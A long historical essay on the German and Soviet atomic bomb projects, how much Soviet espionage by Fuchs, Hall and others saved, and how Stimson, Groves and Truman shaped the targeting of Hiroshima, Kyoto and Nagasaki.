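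*Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (Wellerstein, 2016) notes that German Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would take between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a range that includes the true critical mass of 46 kilograms. Popp and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that nobody in Germany had any idea how much uranium a bomb would take. But the Army gave up the project that same year, and the range was too wide to be much use for planning factories.

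### Heisenberg and the Farm Hall recordings

Much of the argument has been about Heisenberg because he was the project's most respected scientist. After Germany surrendered, the Allies held him and nine other scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with microphones hidden in the walls, where they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

Heisenberg at first didn't "believe a word of the whole thing". Walker writes that Heisenberg doubted the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, and that Hahn reminded him he had once said a bomb needed very little. A week or so later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a better but still inaccurate calculation. Walker attributes much of the confusion to the vague news reports and the Germans' wish to believe that they had not been completely outdone. That may explain the disbelief, but not why Heisenberg had given two such different figures. Popp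 and colleagues think he had never tried to calculate a critical mass, which seems the most natural explanation.

Heisenberg's motives are harder to establish. On the evening of the news about Hiroshima, Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said he did not believe that. Bagge, talking privately to Diebner, called the idea absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker "but not for all of us". Heisenberg told the group that he had never thought they would make a bomb and had been glad, at the bottom of his heart, to be working on a reactor.

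The recordings are unusually candid because the scientists did not know about the microphones. Walther Gerlach, who ran the project late in the war, warned Hahn not to admit in front of the British officers that they could have tried harder. But the scientists were also trying out explanations on one another, and their memories were unreliable. On 6 August Heisenberg said that an official had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, and he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he said that he had told an SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

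The transcripts are also wartime English translations that the British made on the spot (Europhysics News, 2007). Unsurprisingly, writers have used the same conversations to support radically different arguments (Dahn, 2021, *The Use and Abuse of Nuclear History*).

Gottstein reads the evidence more sympathetically, concluding that Heisenberg judged a bomb possible in principle but impracticable during the war. An essay in The New York Review of Books supports the view that the physicists were relieved not to have to decide whether to work on a weapon. Neither view depends on sabotage, which Wellerstein says very few historians believe in because there is no proof of it and the scientists seem to have been working hard.

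Heisenberg's remark at Farm Hall fits this reading. He said that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government put 120,000 men on the project. He may have been referring to the nerve needed to stake so much on an uncertain result, rather than to a moral objection to the bomb. Bagge said that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off".

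Heisenberg and Weizsäcker's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 does not settle the question either. After the war, the two Germans said they had hoped physicists on both sides would refuse to build bombs. Walker thinks Heisenberg wanted to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared American bombs on Germany. The accounts of the meeting date from long afterwards, when both Heisenberg and Bohr had strong reasons to remember it in a certain way.

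Heisenberg probably did set back research on plutonium. Popp and colleagues say that, with Weizsäcker's help, he blocked plans to move Bohr's cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany. Wolfgang Gentner, a German physicist, likewise kept the Uranium Club from using the cyclotron in Paris. These were the only two machines that could have given Germany an early start on plutonium. But Germany had no bomb programme for either man to defy, and a few micrograms of plutonium would not have created one.

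More enthusiasm from Heisenberg would have mattered most in 1940. If he had worked out the critical mass that spring and taken it to the Army, Germany might have had its small chance. Popp and colleagues think a project had to begin by a date two years before he met Speer, so how hard he pressed at that meeting made little difference. Other scientists could also have done the calculation. Bothe, Harteck and Weizsäcker were capable physicists or chemists in the same project. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, who worked outside it, described a reactor for making plutonium.

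### A war that was always about to end

In Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, Heisenberg blames German officials, saying that they expected an early decision in the war and that any big project "which did not promise quick returns was specifically forbidden". Diebner made much the same complaint in private at Farm Hall.

German officials had good reasons to reject a bomb in both 1940 and 1941. In June 1940, when a plutonium project would have had to begin, Germany was defeating France, and the war seemed likely to end before Germany needed a new weapon. Eighteen months later the war was going badly, and the Army wanted only weapons it could use soon. The scientists could not deliver a bomb that quickly.

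Becker's death may have made a difference. In April 1940 the high command of the armed forces blamed his office for a shortage of ammunition, and he killed himself. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science, and nothing changed when the possibility of plutonium appeared two months later. Becker would have been better able to see plutonium's importance. But he had himself set up a small project under a junior official, and while under attack for failing to supply shells, he would have been badly placed to ask for billions of marks for a weapon that might take four years.

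Germany also had no equivalent of Groves, as Wellerstein notes. But Groves arrived after Roosevelt had approved the bomb, and a German Groves would have had no bomb programme to manage. At the approval stage, Germany lacked both a scientific case for a bomb and someone like Bush who could take that case to the head of state and come back with a programme.

Wellerstein thinks the American decision needs more explaining than the German one. Deciding in 1941 that a bomb could be ready in time meant risking an enormous sum on work that nobody had done, and the Americans finished only just before the war ended. Speer's refusal was sensible given the evidence he had. Even Popp and colleagues, who criticise the scientists harshly, consider it reasonable that the Army never seriously planned for a bomb.

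### The scientists Germany drove out

The Nazis had reduced their chances of building a bomb years before fission was discovered. According to Ord, ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel prizes left Germany soon after Hitler came to power in 1933. So did half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before then. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, personally warned Hitler about the damage that year. Ord considers the shortage of exceptional scientists the main thing that might have made a German bomb impractical.

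Exceptional scientists alone would not have supplied the heavy water or the factories, so the expulsions probably mattered more to Germany's failure to calculate how much uranium a bomb needed. Popp and colleagues think the physicists who remained were more than capable of doing what Frisch and Peierls did, and note that the two groups had learned from many of the same teachers. But someone had to think of asking the question, and that became less likely once half the people in the field had gone. The Nazis drove out many possible substitutes for Heisenberg at once, and several of them went to Britain and the United States.

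The refugees also had a stronger motive. Frisch later said that he went ahead because "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea". The Germans were less afraid of an Allied bomb, though Heisenberg's lecture to the officials shows that there was some concern.

The expulsion of Jewish scientists probably affected the race more than any other decision in Germany, but its effect is difficult to quantify. A government that let them stay would have been so different from Hitler's that it might not have started the war. The claim that the expulsions helped the Allies is safer than the claim that they prevented a German bomb. Without Frisch and Peierls, the British case for a uranium bomb would have come later. An equivalent memorandum written in Germany would have recommended enriching uranium, which Germany could not have done on the necessary scale, so it would have helped Germany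 build a bomb only if it had led someone to plutonium.

### The bomb the Allies feared

Walker believes that the German project mattered most because of how others perceived it. Without the threat of a German bomb, he argues, the United States would not have had its own in the summer of 1945. That is plausible, though by late 1941 the Americans also had the MAUD report as a reason to build a bomb.

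The Allies had some evidence that the threat was small. During the war German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many of them by the scientists a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals in the early years and saw no sign of a crash programme, which he found "reassuring". But in March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a new German paper on uranium and warned that the apparent ignorance in it might be a deception.

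Oppenheimer's caution was reasonable, because nobody could safely base war plans on what German physicists chose to publish. But Soviet scientists read Heisenberg's wartime book on cosmic rays and correctly concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb.

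## Planners and spies in the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American experts expected. Its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers copied it. The spies probably saved the programme between six months and a year and a half. But a description of the bomb was no use without plutonium, and the Soviet Union spent most of the four years after Hiroshima finding uranium and building a reactor to make plutonium from it.

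### A small wartime project

Soviet physicists were well placed to start on a bomb. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) says that the Radium Institute in Leningrad had Europe's first cyclotron by 1937. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, close to the MAUD committee's figure. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that they used the same published paper by Peierls that the Frisch–Peierls memorandum drew on. Germany invaded in June 1941, before they could publish, and nearly all the work stopped.

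Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, tried to restart Soviet fission research. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for new papers on fission and found none. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to officials and then to Stalin.

Without Flerov's letters, Stalin would probably still have ordered a study of the uranium bomb at about the same time, because he was hearing much the same from other people. In March 1942 Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, sent him a summary of what spies had learned about British work. That spring the physicist Abram Ioffe and Sergei Kaftanov, an official to whom Flerov had already written, proposed a research centre. Reports of German work also reached Stalin, and on 28 September 1942 he signed the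 order, drafted by Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Ioffe, who was 63, declined to lead the project and recommended Igor Kurchatov, who was 40. Kurchatov had been protecting ships against mines, and doubted that he should leave war work for a weapon that could not be ready before the war ended. In April 1944 his Moscow laboratory employed only 74 people, of whom 25 were scientists.

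### What the spies passed on

In September 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. It arrived around the time that Bush took the same findings to Roosevelt, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap because the information from Cairncross and his fellow spies seemed too good. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Beria's suspicion probably caused little delay, since the country had hardly any scientists or uranium to spare that year.

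Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British project, offered to spy for the Soviets in late 1941, according to OSTI. He passed on British research, then American work on gaseous diffusion. After he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, he described the implosion bomb and explained why a plutonium gun would not work. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently told the Soviets about the implosion bomb and how to purify plutonium. Ord dates Hall's disclosure to October 1944, but also says the Soviets learned in March 1945 that implosion might be useful.

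The reports that reached Kurchatov in March 1943 changed the direction of his work. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with the uranium and moderator evenly mixed, and had worked out that these would need enriched uranium. The reports showed that the British and Americans expected to use natural uranium. Soviet physicists then thought about uneven arrangements and came up with the lattice almost immediately.

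They also learned that a reactor would produce plutonium. On 22 March Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising the project, that if the new element behaved like uranium-235, they could make it in a reactor and use it in a bomb. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he told Pervukhin that espionage had provided "very important guidelines".

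Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. He shared some of the intelligence material with Khariton, who later ran the bomb laboratory. Others assumed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems, or admired Kurchatov's scientific intuition. Beria was also slow to share information from Los Alamos, which The New York Review of Books suggests he did not entirely trust. So the scientists probably redid some work that the spies had already reported.

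From August 1945, people in the Soviet programme could also read the Smyth Report, which mostly confirmed what spies had told them. But the first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down Hanford's first reactor. The American government removed that sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers noticed the omission when they compared the two line by line.

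### Stalin and Beria

The spies did not persuade Stalin to hurry. In May 1945, two months before the first American test, Beria and Kurchatov asked him for only another 400 people for the laboratory. Soviet agents then reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July, but Stalin still did not order a crash programme.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria, with power to give orders to every ministry, and a new directorate to build the factories. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to worry about the expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of whom were mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

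Almost any Soviet leader would have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima, but few could have made it the top priority of a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, thinks American experts failed to allow for this. Groves was right that Soviet industry was in ruins, but Stalin could take factories from Eastern Europe and ignore the needs of his own population. A leader who could not do so might have got the bomb a year or more later, though this is only a guess.

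Beria's own effect was probably smaller. Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, called him a first-class manager who gave the work the scope and energy it needed. They thought much less of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who had supervised it before him. But the project was small under Molotov, and the country was in the middle of a war. According to Holloway, Beria took over at the end of 1944, about eight months before Hiroshima. The work sped up somewhat in those months, but it remained a laboratory project until Stalin's order in August.

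Stalin also had other experienced managers. Georgi Malenkov had overseen combat aircraft production and Boris Vannikov had run the munitions industry, and both were on the Special Committee. Neither controlled the secret police, which supplied Beria with prison labour and made officials afraid to fail him. But Stalin could have ordered the police to cooperate with any manager he chose.

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa thought Beria's ignorance was a handicap, and wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa left the committee the next month and later lost his institute. Beria never learned to trust the scientists. When one of them showed him some plutonium and invited him to feel its warmth, he replied that they could have heated it. Replacing Beria with Malenkov or Vannikov might have delayed the bomb by some months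 or not at all.

### The German uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. The mines in Central Asia had employed only 565 people that April, and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal for an experimental reactor. His suppliers had produced their first ingot in December 1944, and it weighed a little over a kilogram.

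In May 1945 a Soviet team went to Germany to look for uranium and scientists. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. They were lucky to get it, because American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone. A plant near Moscow turned the German uranium into reactor fuel in the second half of 1946, and the experimental reactor started that December. Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying the find had saved them a year in building the reactor.

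The German uranium probably brought the bomb forward by less than Kurchatov's year, perhaps by about six months. The reactor that made the plutonium held another 120 to 130 tons of uranium. Since 100 tons of oxide contain about 85 tons of metal, the German stock could have supplied about half of what the two reactors needed together. Much of the rest came from the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, where the Soviets found large deposits in 1946. By 1948 they had far more miners and could have replaced 85 tons much faster than in 1946.

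The spies were also responsible for some of that gain. Soviet physicists searched for uranium in May 1945 because they already had a project that needed it, and the reports from Britain had helped create that project. If the Soviet Union had started from nothing after Hiroshima, someone else might have found the uranium first.

### What held up the first test

Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The bomb surprised the Americans, but to the Soviet leadership it was about two years late.

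Setting the Soviet dates beside the American ones helps to show where the time went:

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme begins | September 1942 | August 1945 |
| First reactor runs | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First plutonium from it | February 1945 | April 1949 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
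| Time from first reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months |

The Soviet Union took about as long as the United States to get from a first reactor to a first bomb, even though it had the American plans. This suggests that reactors and chemical plants determined how long the work took. The plans may still have saved time, because a poorer country recovering from an invasion would otherwise have been slower. The Soviets fell furthest behind at the beginning, when they needed sixteen months to get their first reactor running, largely because they were short of uranium.

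The large plutonium reactor caused the next delay, with trouble starting almost as soon as it began running in June 1948. Fuel rods swelled, leaked and stuck to the graphite, some of the fuel melted, and in January 1949 workers began taking the reactor apart to repair it. Radiation badly injured many of them, and Kurchatov himself received a dangerous dose. Holloway recalls that the repairs closed the reactor for a year. That is hard to fit into the fourteen months between its start and the test, but the repairs certainly delayed the project by some months. At its planned power of 100 megawatts, the reactor could have made enough plutonium for a bomb in about 80 days, so without these problems it might have done so by the autumn of 1948.

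The bomb designers had much more time. Their laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, three years before it could have had enough plutonium for a bomb. Los Alamos made implosion work less than a year after it reorganised in August 1944, although it already had useful results before the reorganisation. Even if the Soviets had needed twice as long without the American design, they might still have finished before the plutonium arrived.

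Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists might not have known they needed implosion. The high rate of spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium was completely new to them, and without his information they might have spent those years on a gun-type bomb, which would not have worked with that plutonium. But they had a reactor from December 1946 and could have made small samples in it. They also had Flerov, one of the discoverers of spontaneous fission, who would likely have checked. They would probably have found the problem in 1947 or 1948, leaving a year or two to solve it before August 1949, when they tested their first bomb.

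The spies' information on shaping plutonium may have been worth more. Soviet chemists could not practise with useful amounts of the metal until April 1949, only four and a half months before the test, so this step had little or no slack. The New York Review of Books says that the spies must have saved months of trial and error. Nearly all of that saving would have brought the test forward.

Fuchs's reports on gaseous diffusion did not help build the first Soviet bomb. Even with his reports, the Soviet diffusion plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if the plant had worked sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb.

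### Estimates of the time saved

The best-known official estimate is from *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), in which the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. They were Fuchs, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, the Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass and the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo. The staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945.

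That comparison is not a good guide to the Soviet project, because the Soviets were short of uranium, whereas the Americans had been short of knowledge. The list of spies is also unreliable. It omits Hall and includes Pontecorvo, who the staff admitted might have passed on nothing before he fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test.

The same study quotes William Laurence, the science reporter of *The New York Times*, who wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues thought he had saved the Soviets at least a year. Laurence himself estimated three to ten years. In 1948 he had predicted a Soviet bomb in about four years, so the low end of his estimate is close to the error in that forecast.

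CIA analysts went to the other extreme. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that until at least 1950 they did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project, because they thought the shortage of rich uranium ore cancelled out any advantage. They were right to focus on uranium, but the reports of March 1943 show that the spies had some effect.

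The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, puts the saving at two years. His main reason is that the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when they could have read about it in the Smyth Report. Kurchatov had only a few dozen people and almost no uranium, so he could not make full use of those 29 months. Even so, by August 1945 a Moscow factory had worked out how to make pure enough graphite, and his laboratory had a cyclotron that could produce traces of plutonium. But the uranium fuel was not ready until late 1946, so the graphite could have come later without delaying the first reactor.

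Scientists from the Soviet programme tend to give the spies less credit. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) reject the claim that intelligence officers, and not physicists, were responsible for the bomb. Other Russian scientists estimate that espionage saved a year at most. The scientists have reputations to protect, and many were upset to learn in old age that ideas they had thought were Soviet came from Los Alamos. Former intelligence officers, in turn, have an incentive to overstate what the spies contributed.

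| Who | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence analysts, to 1950 | none | The shortage of uranium ore mattered more |
| Other Russian scientists | a year at most | Experience of the project |
| Fuchs's Los Alamos colleagues | at least a year | Their knowledge of what he had seen |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | at least 18 months | What the same knowledge would have saved the Americans |
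| Rhodes | two years | Learning about plutonium in 1943 instead of 1945 |
| Holloway | months or even years | The spies' reports and Soviet records |
| Laurence | 3 to 10 years | Personal conviction |

### The copied bomb and the Soviet design

Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The Soviets tested an improved design on 24 September 1951. Weapons and Warfare says it weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and was twice as powerful, with a yield of 40 kilotons, while Gordin puts the yield at 38 kilotons.

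The 25 months between the two tests are a rough upper limit on the time copying saved. If the designers had refused to copy and waited until their own bomb was ready, the first test would have come by September 1951, provided that they could have designed it equally fast without building the copy first. That assumption is generous, since they must have learned a good deal from building the copy. But they had given the copy priority, and the 1951 bomb contained uranium-235, which they did not have until that year. They could probably have tested a simpler plutonium bomb of their own well before then.

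This makes Laurence's range very hard to believe, and two years looks high too. The help with shaping plutonium probably saved a few months. The American design may have saved several more, if Soviet designers would not have finished their own in time. The early start on reactors may also have saved a few months. Six to eighteen months seems a fair range for all the spies together, which would put the first test without them between early 1950 and early 1951.

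### The American forecasts

American surprise at the first Soviet test is an unreliable measure of the spies' effect. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 CIA analysts thought mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The British forecast, January 1951, was closer.

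Scientists and generals disagreed even more. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that it would take about five years. As late as 1948 Oppenheimer thought the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come".

The Soviets finished almost four years before the analysts' estimate of mid-1953, but that gap is not a good measure of the time the spies saved, because the analysts' main mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys and missed deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals. They also dismissed good evidence of a larger supply. In early 1947 a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month,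 when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated that this was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore.

One of their calculations was much better than the official forecast. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. They assumed that the remaining work would take 31 months, as it had taken the Americans, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a bomb. The Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and with that date the same method would have given the summer of 1949.

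The method did not account for espionage. Its success may have been partly luck, since the spies' help may have offset the problems with the plutonium reactor. But if the Americans had known when Kurchatov's reactor started, they could have got the date right without knowing about Fuchs.

### Could the Soviets have managed without Fuchs?

The congressional study called Fuchs the most damaging spy in the history of nations. This claim would have been harder to defend if Hall's spying had been known at the time. By October 1945 Fuchs had supplied a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, but Hall had already described the bomb to the Soviets. Greenglass had provided sketches of the explosive parts, but he was a machinist and could not answer the Soviets' mathematical questions.

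Hall was only a partial substitute for Fuchs. He was much more junior than Fuchs, who belonged to the theoretical division and had also worked on British research and gaseous diffusion. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would still have known in 1945 that they needed implosion and roughly how it worked, but they would have had to calculate more of the details themselves. They had more than three years to do so. Considering only the bomb design, losing Fuchs might have delayed them by a few months or not at all. Losing Hall but keeping Fuchs would probably have delayed them even less, while losing both could have delayed them by much more than the sum of the two separate delays.

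Having two sources also made each more useful. Beria was no more trusting in 1945 than he had been with Cairncross, but he had better reason to believe two physicists who described the same bomb without working together.

The Soviets might easily have lost Fuchs as a source. They lost contact with him in early 1944 and only later found out that he had moved to Los Alamos. His courier was Harry Gold, whom Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes as completely inconspicuous. Gold also collected material from Greenglass, so the Americans could have cut off both sources by catching Gold. Hall used a different courier, his friend Saville Sax, and would probably have kept supplying information.

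## Who decided how the bombs were used

In the spring of 1945, American officers and scientists were choosing a Japanese city as a target for the atomic bomb. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb at all. Officials did argue about where, when and how to use it, and a few individuals changed those decisions.

### A decision in pieces

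The closest thing to a presidential decision was an order of 25 July 1945, which Gosling says Groves wrote. It authorised the Air Force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, as soon as the weather was clear enough for the crew to see the target. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, approved the order and almost certainly discussed it with Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April. But Truman never signed this or any other order to use the bomb.

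By then other people had made most of the important decisions about how the bombs would be used. Los Alamos had designed the bomb to flatten light buildings, which in Japan were mostly wooden houses. In December 1944 William Parsons, the laboratory's head of ordnance, was asking only which Japanese city to destroy first. A Target Committee of officers and scientists began meeting on 27 April 1945. It rejected isolated military targets because the bomb might miss them, and on 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The committee wanted to aim at the centre of the city rather than at the factories, because the factories were on the outskirts.

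Stimson and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had not seen these recommendations when they discussed the bomb on 29 May. Marshall proposed a very different plan, which was to hit a military target first, such as a large naval base, and if that failed, to warn people to leave manufacturing areas before destroying those areas. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) calls him the only high-level official on record as having doubts before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities. That is a little unfair to Stimson, who had told Truman on 16 May that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to new weapons.

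Two days after his talk with Marshall, Stimson met the Interim Committee, a group advising him on atomic policy. Marshall left at lunchtime and missed the discussion of targets. James Conant suggested targeting a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, and Stimson agreed. They also agreed to give no warning. Groves, who was there, knew the Target Committee meant to aim at the middle of a city, but he did not correct them. Malloy thinks Groves's silence helped Stimson believe he was not deliberately targeting civilians.

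If Marshall had stayed for the afternoon, he might have argued for his preferred target, a naval base, which nobody did in his absence. He would probably have lost, because Oppenheimer and Groves both wanted a built-up target and the bomb was designed to destroy houses.

### Stimson and Kyoto

The Target Committee had ranked Kyoto first. The city had more than a million people, several war factories and a new aircraft-engine plant. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the committee also thought that people in an intellectual centre would better appreciate what the weapon meant.

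On 30 May Stimson sent for Groves and asked to see the target list. Groves tried to delay, saying he wanted to show it to Marshall first. In Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin", and had him send for the report while they waited. Stimson struck out Kyoto. On 1 June he told Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Force, not to bomb Kyoto without his permission. Conventional bombers had avoided the city since mid-May, but only because the planners were saving it for the atomic bomb.

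Groves kept trying to get Kyoto back on the target list. On 21 July Stimson was at Potsdam, near Berlin, where Truman was meeting Churchill and Stalin. George Harrison telegraphed Stimson that all his military advisers in Washington "definitely favor your pet city". Stimson replied that he had decided against it and that Truman had confirmed the decision. Both messages are in *Department of the Army Files*.

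Stimson raised Kyoto with Truman again on 24 July. He argued that destroying the city could leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Stimson had come to Potsdam without an invitation from Truman, so the conversation might never have happened.

*Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) disputes the popular story, repeated in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, that Stimson saved Kyoto because he had spent his honeymoon there. Stimson married in 1893, visited Kyoto briefly in 1926 and stayed one night in 1929. Wellerstein could not find the honeymoon story in any serious biography, and the earliest version he found was in a British newspaper from 2002. He suspects that Stimson felt guilty about the firebombing of Japan, which he had failed to stop, and came up with the strategic reasons for sparing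 Kyoto afterwards. *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto* (Writers in Kyoto, 2025) also points to guilt. The evidence is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Stimson meant what he told Truman.

Nobody other than Stimson seems likely to have kept Kyoto off the target list. Arnold told Stimson in July 1945 that he agreed about Kyoto, but he had not raised the objection himself. Groves said in an interview around 1963 that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed if Stimson had not objected.

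The changes to the list suggest what Stimson's decision meant for other cities:

| Date in 1945 | Targets |
|---|---|
| 10–11 May | Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, Kokura, Niigata |
| 28 May | Kyoto, Hiroshima, Niigata |
| 23 July | Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata |
| 25 July | Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata, Nagasaki |

Harrison's telegram of 21 July mentioned four possible targets, including Kyoto. Two days later, with Kyoto excluded, he named only three. Nagasaki was added in time for the order of 25 July, apparently to replace Kyoto. Stimson saved Kyoto but did not reduce the number of bombs. If he had given way, the first bomb would probably have fallen on Kyoto and the second on Hiroshima or Kokura, and Nagasaki might have escaped.

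### The second bomb

Under the July order, the Air Force could drop further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody had to ask Truman before bombing a second city.

The planners had scheduled the second mission for 11 August but moved it to the 9th because bad weather was forecast. In a memoir passage excerpted in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief that two bombs*, Groves recalls that the scientific staff warned him the change would add considerable uncertainty. "I decided, however, that we should take the chance", he writes. Alex Wellerstein gives more credit for choosing the dates to the officers on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew. Both accounts could be right, if the officers proposed the change and Groves approved it.

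The primary target on August 9 was the arsenal at Kokura. Cloud, and smoke from nearby raids, kept the crew from sighting on it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Bombing of Nagasaki, August 9, 1945*. The pilot, Charles Sweeney, went on to Nagasaki, his secondary target. Nuclear Secrecy notes that Niigata was too far away to be an option. Another pilot with the same orders would probably have made the same choice, so the weather influenced the change of target more than Sweeney did.

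The change of date may have had a much larger effect. Japan's leaders were already meeting to discuss surrender when the bomb hit Nagasaki, and on 10 August they offered to surrender if the Emperor could keep his position. If the planners had kept to the 11th, the bad weather would probably have delayed the mission further, and Truman would have received the Japanese offer before the bomber took off and might have stopped the mission.

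This depends on whether Japan would have offered to surrender without the bombing of Nagasaki. Wellerstein leans towards thinking that it would have, in a post on what would have happened if the first test had failed (Nuclear Secrecy, 2020). He says that Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, which began hours before the Nagasaki bombing, made a stronger impression on the Japanese command than Nagasaki did. If he is right, whoever moved the mission forward by two days may have decided that Nagasaki would be bombed at all. They moved it because of the weather, and nobody seems to have asked whether Japan had had enough time to respond to Hiroshima.

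### Truman's order to stop

On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and could be used after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids".

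Groves later claimed some of the credit for holding back the third bomb. In his account, as retold in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023), he recommended delaying its shipment, then held it back on his own authority when he could not reach Stimson or Marshall. Wellerstein is sceptical in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, a collection of papers he used for a recent book. He says the records from August 1945 show Groves doing everything he could to have the bomb ready, while Groves and other generals pressed for another attack.

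Truman's order probably did not save any lives that month, since Japan surrendered on 14 August, at least three days before the third bomb could have been used. According to the National Security Archive (2017), he was still considering using a third bomb on the 14th. But the order meant that from then on the military needed the President's permission to use an atomic bomb, which it had not needed for Nagasaki.

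### What Truman understood

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025), Wellerstein argues that historians have spent too long asking why Truman decided to drop the bomb. He doubts that Truman made a decision in the usual sense, or understood what his subordinates were about to do. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises the argument that Truman inherited a project that ran without him and mainly left it alone, except in the case of Kyoto. To save that city, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between a civilian Kyoto and a military Hiroshima, and Truman came away thinking that the bomb would hit a military base.

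The best evidence is Truman's *Personal diary, July 25, 1945*, in which he recorded telling Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Hiroshima had a military base, but soldiers made up fewer than 10% of the casualties.

Truman also helped to draft a radio address for 9 August. Wellerstein obtained five of the drafts and explains on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the second described Hiroshima as "purely a military base", wording that remained through the fifth. On 8 August Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the ruined city. The word "purely" was gone from the speech Truman gave the following evening, and he said only that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible".

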